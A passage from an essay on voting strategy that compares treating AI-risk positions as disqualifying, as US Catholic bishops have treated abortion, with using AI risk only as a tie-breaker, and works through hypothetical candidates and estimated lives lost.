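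The bishops have disagreed about how much one issue should count. In 2019 they called abortion "our preeminent priority", over the objection of Robert McElroy, then bishop of San Diego. In 2023 they voted 225 to 11 for an introduction that kept the ranking. But Fox reports that the guides their conference sent to priests in September 2026 don't call abortion preeminent. The guides warn against both treating all issues as equal and focusing on one to the exclusion of others. People who worry about AI have no shared doctrine and nobody with the authority to settle such disputes, so they would probably find it even harder to agree on a rule.

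AI risk also fits the bishops' model imperfectly, because A's decision to leave testing to the companies isn't always wrong. It is a judgment about how to handle a danger, and it might be right if the companies were careful or government tests were useless. A disqualifying rule makes more sense for a candidate who wants to use AI to stay in power after losing an election, or who promises to build a superintelligence while admitting that nobody could control it. The group that backed Harris applied a similar rule to conduct when it ruled out any candidate who had tried to overturn an election.

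Voters can write down such a rule before they know which party's nominee will break it, which makes it harder to bend in favor of a candidate they already like. Both parties can understand it, and a candidate can satisfy it without adopting a whole program. Voters can also apply it without estimating how much a law would reduce the risk of extinction.

But voters still have to decide which positions disqualify a candidate. If opposing compulsory testing doesn't, the worried voter chooses A for the health plan, even though that choice loses a net 11.3 million lives on average by their own estimates. If it does, the skeptical voter rejects A and, by their estimates, a net 918,000 lives are lost. A disqualifying rule is therefore safest for positions so dangerous that both voters would reject the candidate after adding up the effects of every issue.

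### AI as a tie-breaker

Using AI risk as a tie-breaker gives it a much smaller role, because the voter considers it only if the candidates are close on everything else. This suits someone who thinks AI could be extremely dangerous but has almost no idea which candidate would make it safer. If the worried voter is only 51% confident about which candidate that is, the risk difference shrinks to 0.003 points, far below the break-even point. They would be right to choose A unless the candidates were nearly equal on other issues.

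Someone with better evidence about AI risk would waste it by using AI risk only to break ties. Because A's lead of a million lives on the other issues is not a tie, the worried voter would choose A however sure they were that B was safer on AI. The rule's cutoff is also too sharp. If the voter treats a gap of up to 100,000 lives as a tie, AI risk decides the vote when A leads by 99,000 lives but is ignored when A leads by 101,000.

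In a primary, these problems mostly disappear. Suppose two candidates have almost the same plans for health care and taxes, but one signed a law requiring AI companies to submit to outside audits. A voter who is reasonably confident that the audits help can choose that candidate without estimating any of the four factors, and the full calculation would usually give the same answer.
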